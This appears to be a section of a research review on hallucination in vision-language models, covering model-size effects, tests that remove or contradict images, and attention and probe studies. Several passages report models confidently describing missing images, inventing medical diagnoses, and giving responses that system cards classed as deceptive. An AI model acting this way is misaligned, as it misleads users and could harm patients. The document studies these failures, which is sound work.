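None of these comparisons within a family includes a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on simple visual tasks with photographs of celebrities and images of printed words. These tasks test perception, and a wrong choice is not quite the same as a hallucinated statement, but they are still relevant because a model that cannot keep track of what an image shows is more likely to answer from learned expectations.

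In the matching task, the model gets a picture and has to choose the same person or word from four other pictures. The wrong options include similar-looking faces or words that differ by a letter. In the pointing task, the four pictures form a two-by-two grid, and the model has to give the position of the original. Random guessing would be 25% accurate on both tasks. The table gives percent accuracy on unaltered images.

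| Model | Matching faces | Pointing to faces | Matching words | Pointing to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.7 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2 | 64.8 | 75.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.5 | 98.3 | 56.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 24.8 | 45.0 | 23.0 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 55.4 | 84.8 | 66.0 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 78.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 | 69.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.8 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 47.0 |
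| InternVL3.5-14B | 27.7 | 98.5 | 34.0 | 71.3 |

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 20 steps from one model size to the next, often by a wide margin, so the results on these images are better evidence for a benefit from size than against one. The three falls in the table support Anvekar and colleagues, who stress that larger language models do not guarantee better perception.

The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-VL, whose face-matching accuracy fell from 78.2% at 7B to 51.5% at 72B. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 100 faces, which gives the difference a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Poor visual perception is also unlikely, because the 72B model found the right face 98.3% of the time when the same faces appeared in a grid. It even did better at matching when the correct option was blurred, noisy or otherwise altered (65.1%) than when it was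 identical to the original.

The two tasks present the pictures differently and ask for different kinds of answer. The 72B model might mismatch letters and pictures, or reply in a form that the scorer rejects. Similarly, on MM-GCoT it produced excellent boxes in one prompting order and far fewer correct ones in the other. In both cases the larger model could do the visual part of the task under at least one set of instructions.

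Small models seem to do better on a third task. The model gets a face with boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and has to draw the corresponding boxes on another version of the picture. When an image generator had changed the style of that version, Qwen2.5-VL scored 85.3% at 3B, 16.5% at 7B and 39.7% at 72B. Gemma 3 fell from 61.9% at 4B to 25.9% at 27B. But the restyling preserves the layout of the face, so a model could do well by copying the boxes it was given. The smaller models may have done this, while the larger ones may have tried to find the features again and put the boxes in the wrong places.

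Reasoning before answering did not make up for a smaller size. Turning on InternVL3.5-8B's reasoning mode lowered its accuracy from 81.8% to 29.3% at pointing to faces and from 18.8% to 4.0% at matching faces. The 4.0% score is so far below guessing that many replies probably contained no usable answer. Anvekar and colleagues note that some failed reasoning chains ran to around 2,000 tokens.

### Objects that are missing from a robot's surroundings

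Larger models did better overall in a study of household robots, but their advantage depended on what was wrong with the instructions. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, asked language models to turn a request such as "put the soap in the washing machine" into a set of goals for a simulated robot. They then created mismatches between the request and the robot's surroundings:

- They added an absent object to the request, such as a warning not to bump into a printer.
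- They removed an object that the task required.
- They replaced all the objects in the scene with unrelated ones, which made the task impossible.

They also tried replacing object names with synonyms, which usually caused fewer errors. The table shows how often, in percent, selected models included an absent object in their goals in VirtualHome, a simulated home.

| Model | Object added to the request | Required object removed | Whole scene unrelated |
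|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5 | 36.6 | 66.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.0 | 46.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 72.7 | 47.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0 | 46.7 | 60.1 |
| Mistral Large | 8.7 | 54.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 31.1 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 20.1 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that smaller models hallucinate more. The difference is very large for added objects but almost disappears when the whole scene is unrelated to the request. When a required object is missing, Llama-3.3-70B does worse than Llama-3-8B. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

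The score for added objects partly measures how a model handles a warning. In one example, the user says not to bump into a printer that isn't there, and the model adds the goal of not touching a printer. That goal counts as a hallucination, though it would be harmless. The larger models may simply be better at leaving out irrelevant instructions. Models should refuse impossible tasks, but most of the larger ones were no more willing to do so than the smaller ones.

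HEAL is also mainly a test of reading. The models receive the scene as a written list of objects and their states, so their errors are weak evidence about vision. In a small additional test, three multimodal models received only an image of the scene. The rate for added objects was 31.8% for Qwen-VL-7B, 46.9% for Llama-11B-Vision and 36.7% for Gemma 3-12B. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but the three come from different developers, so size may not be the reason. Adding the written list to the image reduced the rates to 24.4%, 36.4% and 24.1%.

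### Accuracy and admitting uncertainty

A model can be better at answering questions about images and worse at recognising when it has no basis for an answer. CoSimUE includes 100 questions that a model cannot answer from the image. Half ask for missing information, such as the city where someone took the photograph. The rest ask for subjective opinions or for physical details that no one could determine by looking, such as whether a shirt is pure cotton.

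Six language models rate each reply from 0 for a definite statement to 1 for an uncertain one. The total is out of 100 and is higher for models whose replies express more uncertainty. The table compares this score with accuracy on the paired questions.

| Model | Both answers in a pair right (%) | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 85.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.7 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 38.6 |
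| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.4 | 45.2 |

GPT-5 was right on more pairs than LLaVA-1.6-13B but had a much lower uncertainty score. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's parameter count, so this comparison is evidence about capability, not size. Within LLaVA-1.6, going from 7B to 13B gave a small gain, from 56.6 to 60.0. At 7B, moving from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6 raised the score by 45 points, again far more than the larger language model did.

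However, the score measures how tentative a reply sounds, not whether it is correct. The judges are asked only whether the text is definite or uncertain. "The photograph does not show who owns the car" is a good answer to a question about the car's owner, but a judge could easily call it definite. A guess such as "It might be Paris" would earn credit. GPT-5's low score might come partly from firm, accurate refusals.

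The benchmark also does not penalize hedging when the answer is clear. MiniGPT-4 scored higher than GPT-5 on uncertainty but did little better than guessing on the paired questions. Close agreement between the six judges does not help with either problem, because they all follow the same instructions. All six are also among the models tested. The result shows that strong performance on visual questions does not guarantee cautious wording, but GPT-5's lower uncertainty score does not establish that it invents more answers.

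### When a hallucinated caption becomes part of the question

*HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found an irregular effect of size, but it studied what happens after a hallucination. A model writes several captions for an image, and automatic checkers vote on whether each one is faithful. A model then answers a question using the image and either a faithful or a hallucinated caption. The difference in accuracy shows how false text affects later reasoning.

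| Model | Accuracy with a faithful caption (%) | Accuracy with a hallucinated caption (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.0 | 52.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.4 | 68.7 | +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 68.6 | −4.9 |

A false caption can help a model answer correctly. In one case, a caption of a skin lesion mentions a blood-vessel pattern that is not in the image, and this detail leads the model to correctly diagnose a harmless growth. Because the questions require a yes or no, a false clue can push a model towards the right answer without helping it interpret the image. Some captions labelled as hallucinated may also have contained useful, accurate details, since the checkers agreed with human labels on 83.7% of 180 captions.

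The 32B and 72B models were almost equally accurate with hallucinated captions, but the 72B model did much better with faithful ones, which is why the sign of the effect differs between them. The paper suggests that very large models may already get the information they need from a faithful caption. These figures don't measure how often each model would produce a false caption itself, so they cannot be used to rank the three sizes by hallucination rate.

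## Tests that remove the image or contradict it

A model that correctly answers a question about a photograph without seeing it did not need it for that answer. Researchers therefore check benchmarks by removing the images and counting how many answers are still right.

This result is better evidence about the questions than about the model. A model that calls a banana yellow without a photograph may still use the photograph when it has one, and would then call a red banana red. To test this, researchers have to create a conflict between the image and what the model expects or has already written. HallusionBench and CoSimUE do this with edited images. Another method is to insert a false statement that the image disproves.

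### Confident descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a question refers to an image they haven't been given. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models received only the question, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. GPT-5 then judged whether each response said the image was missing or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a "mirage".

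The frontier models in the test, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Wording made a large difference. When prompts included a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through their APIs, but this advantage disappeared when the user wrote that the message had one attachment. Because this was false, part of the error in that case is misplaced trust in the user.

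The judge's question was also broader than the definition of a mirage. An answer from general knowledge that sounded certain would count as a mirage even if it didn't describe any image.

Asadi and colleagues also used the false attachment notice to study invented diagnoses. Without supplying any images, they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, including a brain MRI and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but diseases together outnumbered it. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which require urgent care. If an app lost a patient's upload, the patient could receive an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

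### Benchmark accuracy without the images

An invented description can still lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six visual benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

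These scores include lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that answered 80% of them correctly with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 50 / 80, or 62.5%, even though it used no textual clues.

The paper gives more detail for three models on the multiple-choice benchmarks MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). The table shows accuracy in percent, with the no-image column calculated from the published counts. The last column includes only the questions left after the cleaning procedure described below.

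| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
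| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. Images added 36 to 40 percentage points to its accuracy, about twice as much as for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may make better use of images, or it may have declined to answer more often when the image was missing, and either would be an improvement.

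These counts conflict with a central claim of Asadi and colleagues' paper, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy images added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images, and images added 36.7 points. The claim also fails for this model on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that the models' dependence on text varies more than the averages imply.

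The gains also show that a model with a high mirage score may still use images. On MedXpertQA-MM, images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 40 points, so they must have corrected its answers on at least roughly 40% of the questions. For questions it answered correctly both with and without the image, the test can't show whether it used the image when it was provided. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

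### Patterns in the questions

Asadi and colleagues trained what they call a "super-guesser" to find out how well a model could answer from textual clues alone. They fine-tuned a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed.

On the benchmark's held-out test, the super-guesser beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations resembled the reference explanations and described features of X-rays it could not have received.

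The result undermines the benchmark as a test of vision, because a model can score highly without seeing the images. It is weaker evidence about the other models. The super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, so it could learn which answers tend to go with which wording. The radiologists had not practised on such questions, and the comparison does not show that the frontier models relied on the same patterns.

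Some evidence suggests that frontier models recognise particular benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. Both benchmarks are public, so the model's training data may have included their questions or discussions of them. The prompts in the main comparison also named the benchmark, which probably raised the mirage scores.

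Benchmark designers often screen for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in five.

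They infer that a model works differently when it assumes an image exists, drawing on patterns it does not use when guessing deliberately. That is possible, but they did not examine the model's internal processing. The extra instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to give a reason for its choice, and the word "guess" may have led it to put in less effort. Either way, screening questions by asking a model to guess misses some that it can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro's designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the table still answered 45% to 50% of its four-option questions correctly without images.

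### B-Clean: removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model on all the questions without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove anything else it can answer.
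4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They skipped the optional step for the three benchmarks in the table. The procedure still removed about three quarters of the questions, leaving 240 of 1,042 on MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 on MMMU-Pro.

Luck accounts for much of this. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a five-option benchmark even if the question text contained no clues. With four options, as on MMMU-Pro, it would remove 58%.

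On MicroVQA, the three models also tended to answer different questions correctly without images. If their correct answers had been independent, about 219 questions would have remained, close to the actual 240. Strong textual clues that all three models could use would have produced more overlap in their correct answers, as happened on the other two benchmarks.

Selection also makes the cleaned scores hard to interpret. The cleaned set keeps only questions that all the models got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. This makes the set a demanding test of whether the image changes the answer. But the procedure also discards any question that some model guessed correctly without the image, even if a model would have answered it from the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random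 guessing, which suggests that the text of the remaining questions favors a wrong answer.

Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for ranking the models that took part in the cleaning. They stress that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, the second- and third-place models swapped places, and the gaps between them after cleaning, 2.0 and 1.1 percentage points, are within sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

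### Newer models and missing images

On Phantom-0, some of the newest model versions had higher mirage rates than older ones. Asadi and colleagues suggest that continued training can make the problem worse. OpenAI's own tests show that it can also greatly reduce the problem, although the improvement did not last.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The o3 model gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by removing important content, such as images, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

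The rate rose again in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, which compares GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same benchmark without its images. When the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as a single integer, the rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the required format over declining to answer. With lenient rules the rate still rose, from 34.1% to 54%, so strict formatting is only part of the reason.

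The August and December figures are not directly comparable because the first test counted responses that a grader classified as deceptive, while the second counted any attempt to answer. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both figures come from the same test. Over the same update, deception in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest overall and still get worse at noticing a missing image.

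Asadi and colleagues found high mirage rates in every model they tested, including GPT-5, despite its good result on missing charts. Training a model to notice a missing chart may not carry over to a missing X-ray or a differently worded request.

Developers' reports from 2026 offer less direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context when information might be missing. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that include images, which is a different ability. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for "input hallucinations", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of that model's system card. These hallucinations include inventing the content of missing inputs and claiming to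 have tools that were not provided.

### A false statement in the model's own reasoning

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested whether models use an image to correct a mistake in their reasoning. They kept the image in place, inserted one false sentence at the start of a model's written reasoning, and let the model continue. In one example, Kimi-VL correctly identifies a cap as black, but answers "red" when its reasoning opens with a statement that the cap is red.

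The test has 3,000 questions, divided equally among GQA photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. Lyu and colleagues ran ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They scored each model only on questions it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. "Recovery" means answering correctly despite an inserted false sentence, and "adoption" means giving the answer that sentence implies.

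On the photographs, the models recovered 49.8% of the time on average and adopted the false answer 46.0% of the time. A neutral sentence in the same position left accuracy at 94.3%, so the interruption itself did little harm. The models recovered more often on charts (69.1%) and mathematics (77.6%), where a false number is more likely to contradict other information in the image.

Uncertainty about the image does not explain the failures. On photographs where a model had given its original answer a probability of at least 99%, average recovery was only 47.5%. Those original answers probably came from the image, since few people or models could guess the colour of an unseen cap so reliably, though high confidence doesn't prove it.

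Replacing the photograph with a written description raised recovery from 50% to 86% on questions the models could answer in both forms. The descriptions made some questions easier, because Lyu and colleagues added a sentence stating the relevant fact whenever the original omitted it. In a subset of questions whose descriptions needed no addition, recovery was still 30.5 percentage points higher with text. The models can evidently reject a false sentence, but they do so much less often when the evidence is visual.

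Larger models did better in the Qwen3.5 family. The table shows results on a subset of 1,500 questions, in percent.

| Model | Unaided accuracy, photographs | Recovery, photographs | Recovery, charts | Recovery, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.8 | 14.1 | 44.9 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.0 | 36.6 | 59.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.0 | 36.8 | 59.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.6 | 50.4 | 77.8 | 92.3 |

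As model size increased from 4B to 35B parameters, unaided accuracy on photographs hardly changed, but recovery rose by 14 points, a benefit that an ordinary accuracy test would not show. MAGIC's self-correction test showed a similar gain with size in Qwen2.5-VL.

The 35B model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4B model, so its advantage may not come from size alone. Differences between families were also much larger. Gemma 4 26B recovered on 84.0% of the photograph questions, while ERNIE-4.5-VL, with 28 billion parameters, recovered on 16.2%. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 3 to 4 billion parameters per token.

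The researchers wrote the false sentences, so the test does not show how often models make such mistakes on their own. Recovery also depended on where the false sentence appeared. When Lyu and colleagues moved it into the user's message, Kimi-VL's recovery on a subset of the photographs rose from 16.9% to 63.5%, while Gemma 4's fell from 83.6% to 37.4%. Gemma 4 was good at checking its own reasoning but deferred to the user. A single score for "trusting text over images" would not show this difference.

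Adding an instruction to check the statement against the image raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points for all ten models. It also led some models to reject true statements. With the instruction, Qwen3.6-35B kept only 79.6% of its correct answers on charts when the inserted statement was true.

Fine-tuning worked better. Lyu and colleagues trained two models on examples of reasoning that checks a false statement against the image and corrects it. For comparison, they trained copies of both models on the same questions with true statements. Across all three kinds of question, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, while its copy reached 69.6%. MiMo-VL-7B rose from 70.3% to 85.2%, while its copy fell to 58.8%. The gains carried over to false statements that began "Looking at the image", a wording absent from the training examples.

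Increasing the weight these two models gave to the image as they generated their answers changed recovery by only −2.7 to +4.7 points. Both models still attended to the relevant object when they adopted the false answer. In those cases, MiMo-VL-7B's attention was 3.9 times as dense inside the object's box as in the rest of the image, compared with 3.8 times when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 1.5 times when it adopted the false answer and 3.1 times when it recovered.

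## Evidence from inside the models: attention and internal representations

A right answer with a wrong box counts against a model on MM-GCoT. But the model generates the box as text, just like the answer, so it could take its answer from the right part of the image and still write the wrong coordinates. Several studies have looked for signs of this inside models.

### What attention maps and probes can show

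When a language model generates a token, each layer draws information from earlier tokens, including the vectors for the image patches. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel, and each set adds up to 1. An attention map shows the weights on the image patches as a heatmap over the image.

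An attention map shows which image patches a head drew information from, but not what that information was or whether it affected the answer. A patch's vector can also carry information about the rest of the image, because the vision encoder has already mixed information across patches. The results also depend on which heads are examined. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) identifies a few heads that consistently locate the object a phrase refers to, even though the average over all heads looks uninformative.

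A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the answer is right. If the probe works on new examples, the vectors contain information related to that property, but the model may not use it. To find out whether an image region or a vector affects the answer, researchers have to change it and check whether the answer changes.

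### Wrong boxes with attention on the right region

In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of misreported boxes. They tested Pixel Reasoner and Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool, two systems that write a box, zoom in on it and then answer. The questions came from V\*, a set about small details in high-resolution photographs. They selected cases in which the answer was wrong and the box had an IoU below 0.1 with the correct box. For each layer, they divided the average attention per patch inside a region by the average over the whole image.

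In the middle layers of both systems, attention was more concentrated on the correct region than on the box given in the answer. In the late layers, it shifted towards that box. This suggests that the models had located the target but lost that information while generating the coordinates.

The sample was small because V\* has 191 questions and Qwen3-VL-8B got about 86% of them right, which left at most about 26 wrong answers to study for that model. These systems also zoom in on their own box before answering, so a wrong box can cause a wrong answer. The study left out right answers with wrong boxes, which are the disputed cases on MM-GCoT.

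The result may also depend on the layer. On a separate set of questions, attention to the correct region peaked most often in layer 22, but it did so for only 19.3% of questions. Wu, Xue and colleagues trained the model to concentrate this attention in layer 22, and trained a separate detector to turn the heatmap into a box. Accuracy on V\* rose from 86.4%, when the model wrote its own coordinates, to 92.1%. Both training steps used annotated boxes, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

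*Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) also treats boxes as text that can be wrong. It uses an internal state to predict which box the model will write, in order to flag boxes on the wrong object.

### The right region and the wrong answer

A model can attend to the right region of an image and still answer wrongly. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested four models on 4,370 questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. Some image patches attract attention whatever the question, so the team divided the attention each patch received by the attention it received when the model was asked for a general description. They then divided the total inside the box marking the correct region by the average total for all boxes of the same size. This ratio was above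 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models could find the text but had trouble reading it. They also tested whether the text's small size causes errors by giving five models an enlarged crop of the correct region along with the original photograph. The table shows accuracy in percent for text that fills less than 0.5% of the image and for text that fills at least 5%.

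| Model | Small text | Small text, with crop | Large text | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 21.8 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

The much larger gains for small text suggest that its size contributed to the errors. A crop also indicates which text to read, which may explain some of the gain on large text. Crops chosen using the model's own attention also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V\*.

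*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on questions with annotated evidence. Deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. These results are averages, so they don't show how many wrong answers fit the pattern.

The team then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the same questions again. Across eight models and four sets of questions, mostly about documents and other text, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average. The table shows the results by model size, along with how well attention located the evidence, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random evidence patch gets more attention than a random patch elsewhere, so 50% is no better than guessing.

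| Model | Exact answers, original image (%) | Exact answers, darkened image (%) | Evidence location (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | 81.2 |

The larger Qwen model's attention identified the evidence less well than the smaller one's, while the two Gemma models were about equal. On exact answers, the larger model in both families gained more from Liu and colleagues' method, although they say it helps small models most. Their largest gain was 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. That test used images darkened according to Qwen2.5-VL's attention because extracting LLaVA-NeXT's own attention caused memory problems.

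Such errors have possible explanations other than blurred details. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows heatmaps in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to the altered part of a picture, such as the legs of a three-legged animal. The paper attributes the model's counting errors to memorised knowledge. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes some cases in which attention misses the relevant region and others in which the model attends to that region but the text gives the wrong attribute.

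### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found that how narrowly a model focuses its attention on an image is almost unrelated to whether it answers correctly. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,090 questions, and two measures of attention focus had correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 with correct answers. Hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so the models did need information from those patches. Neither measure records whether attention falls on the correct object, so they do not test whether attending to that object improves accuracy.

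On POPE's adversarial questions, probes predicted whether an answer was right much better than the models' own output confidence did. The probes' AUROC was 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for output confidence. The Qwen2-VL figure is imprecise because the test set included only about 25 wrong answers. The team held out 200 questions for testing, and the model answers about 87% of POPE questions correctly. On VQAv2, a more general set of questions, PaliGemma's output confidence had a higher AUROC than its probe (0.892 versus 0.795).

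Mann and colleagues also disabled the internal units that the probes relied on most. Disabling five in LLaVA lowered overall accuracy by 2 percentage points, or four questions out of 200. Disabling ten in Qwen2-VL had no effect, even though its probe was the most accurate. The model may store the same information elsewhere, or it may not use what the probe detects.

### Reliance on the image in long answers

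Another way to measure reliance is to compare a model's predictions with and without the image. Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), did this at each point in a caption, using the Hellinger distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

H(p, q) = √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

The distance is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. Suppose that with the image, the next word in a description of a kitchen is "toaster" with 60% probability and "fridge" with 40%. If the probabilities without the image are 10% and 90%, the distance is about 0.39.

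In LLaVA's captions of MSCOCO photographs, the average distance fell and the number of invented objects rose as the text grew longer. A low distance isn't necessarily a sign of error. Once a caption has mentioned a chef, "kitchen" is a likely word with or without the image, because the text already contains what the model took from the picture.

Favero and colleagues also increased the image's influence by boosting words that the image makes more likely, with a stronger boost later in the text. In the kitchen example, a moderate boost would raise "toaster" from 60% to about 95%. This method reduced the percentage of invented objects in LLaVA-13B's captions by 25%. That result is better evidence that weak reliance on the image contributes to hallucination than the two trends alone, since anything that changes steadily over a caption would correlate with both.

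### The Prelim Attention Score and word position

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, turned the same idea into a hallucination detector. Their Prelim Attention Score sums the attention from an object word to the text the model has already written, averaged over the heads in the first layer. A high score is meant to indicate that the model inferred the object from its own earlier words. Across three models and two image collections, the score distinguished invented objects from real ones with an average AUROC of 85.0%.

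They also measured reliance more directly, by comparing the model's score for the object word given the real image with its average score given other images. This version averaged 82.2% and outperformed the attention score on one of the three models, MiniGPT-4. It needs many extra runs, whereas the attention score needs none.

The attention score depends partly on a word's position in the caption, because later words have more earlier text to attend to. If attention were spread evenly over 600 input tokens and the caption so far, the score would be 3% (20 / 620) after 20 tokens and 14% (100 / 700) after 100. Invented objects also tend to come late in captions, so a score that only tracked position would still detect many of them.

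*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used captions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs to compare seven detectors with a baseline that uses only an object word's position in the caption. The table shows AUROC in percent for selected detectors.

| Model | Word probability | Attention to the image | Prelim Attention Score | Position alone |
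|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.3 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.4 | 76.2 | 74.9 | 72.2 |

Position alone nearly matched the Prelim Attention Score on the older models. The internal signals added more on Qwen3-VL, so position does not explain everything. The two LLaVA models were about equally easy to check. The 13B model invented a slightly smaller share of the objects it mentioned than the other LLaVA model did (22.8% versus 25.1%), though the comparison does not control for caption length.

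To separate the effects of position and content, Chen, Yang and colleagues took objects from late in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions and deleted the sentences before them, which made the Prelim Attention Score fall sharply. When they instead replaced those sentences with uninformative text, keeping the object's position about the same, the score barely changed. They estimate that position accounted for about 98% of the fall. Replacing the photograph with a blank grey image while keeping the caption also made little difference to how well the score detected hallucinations, whereas a detector that relied on the image should have failed.

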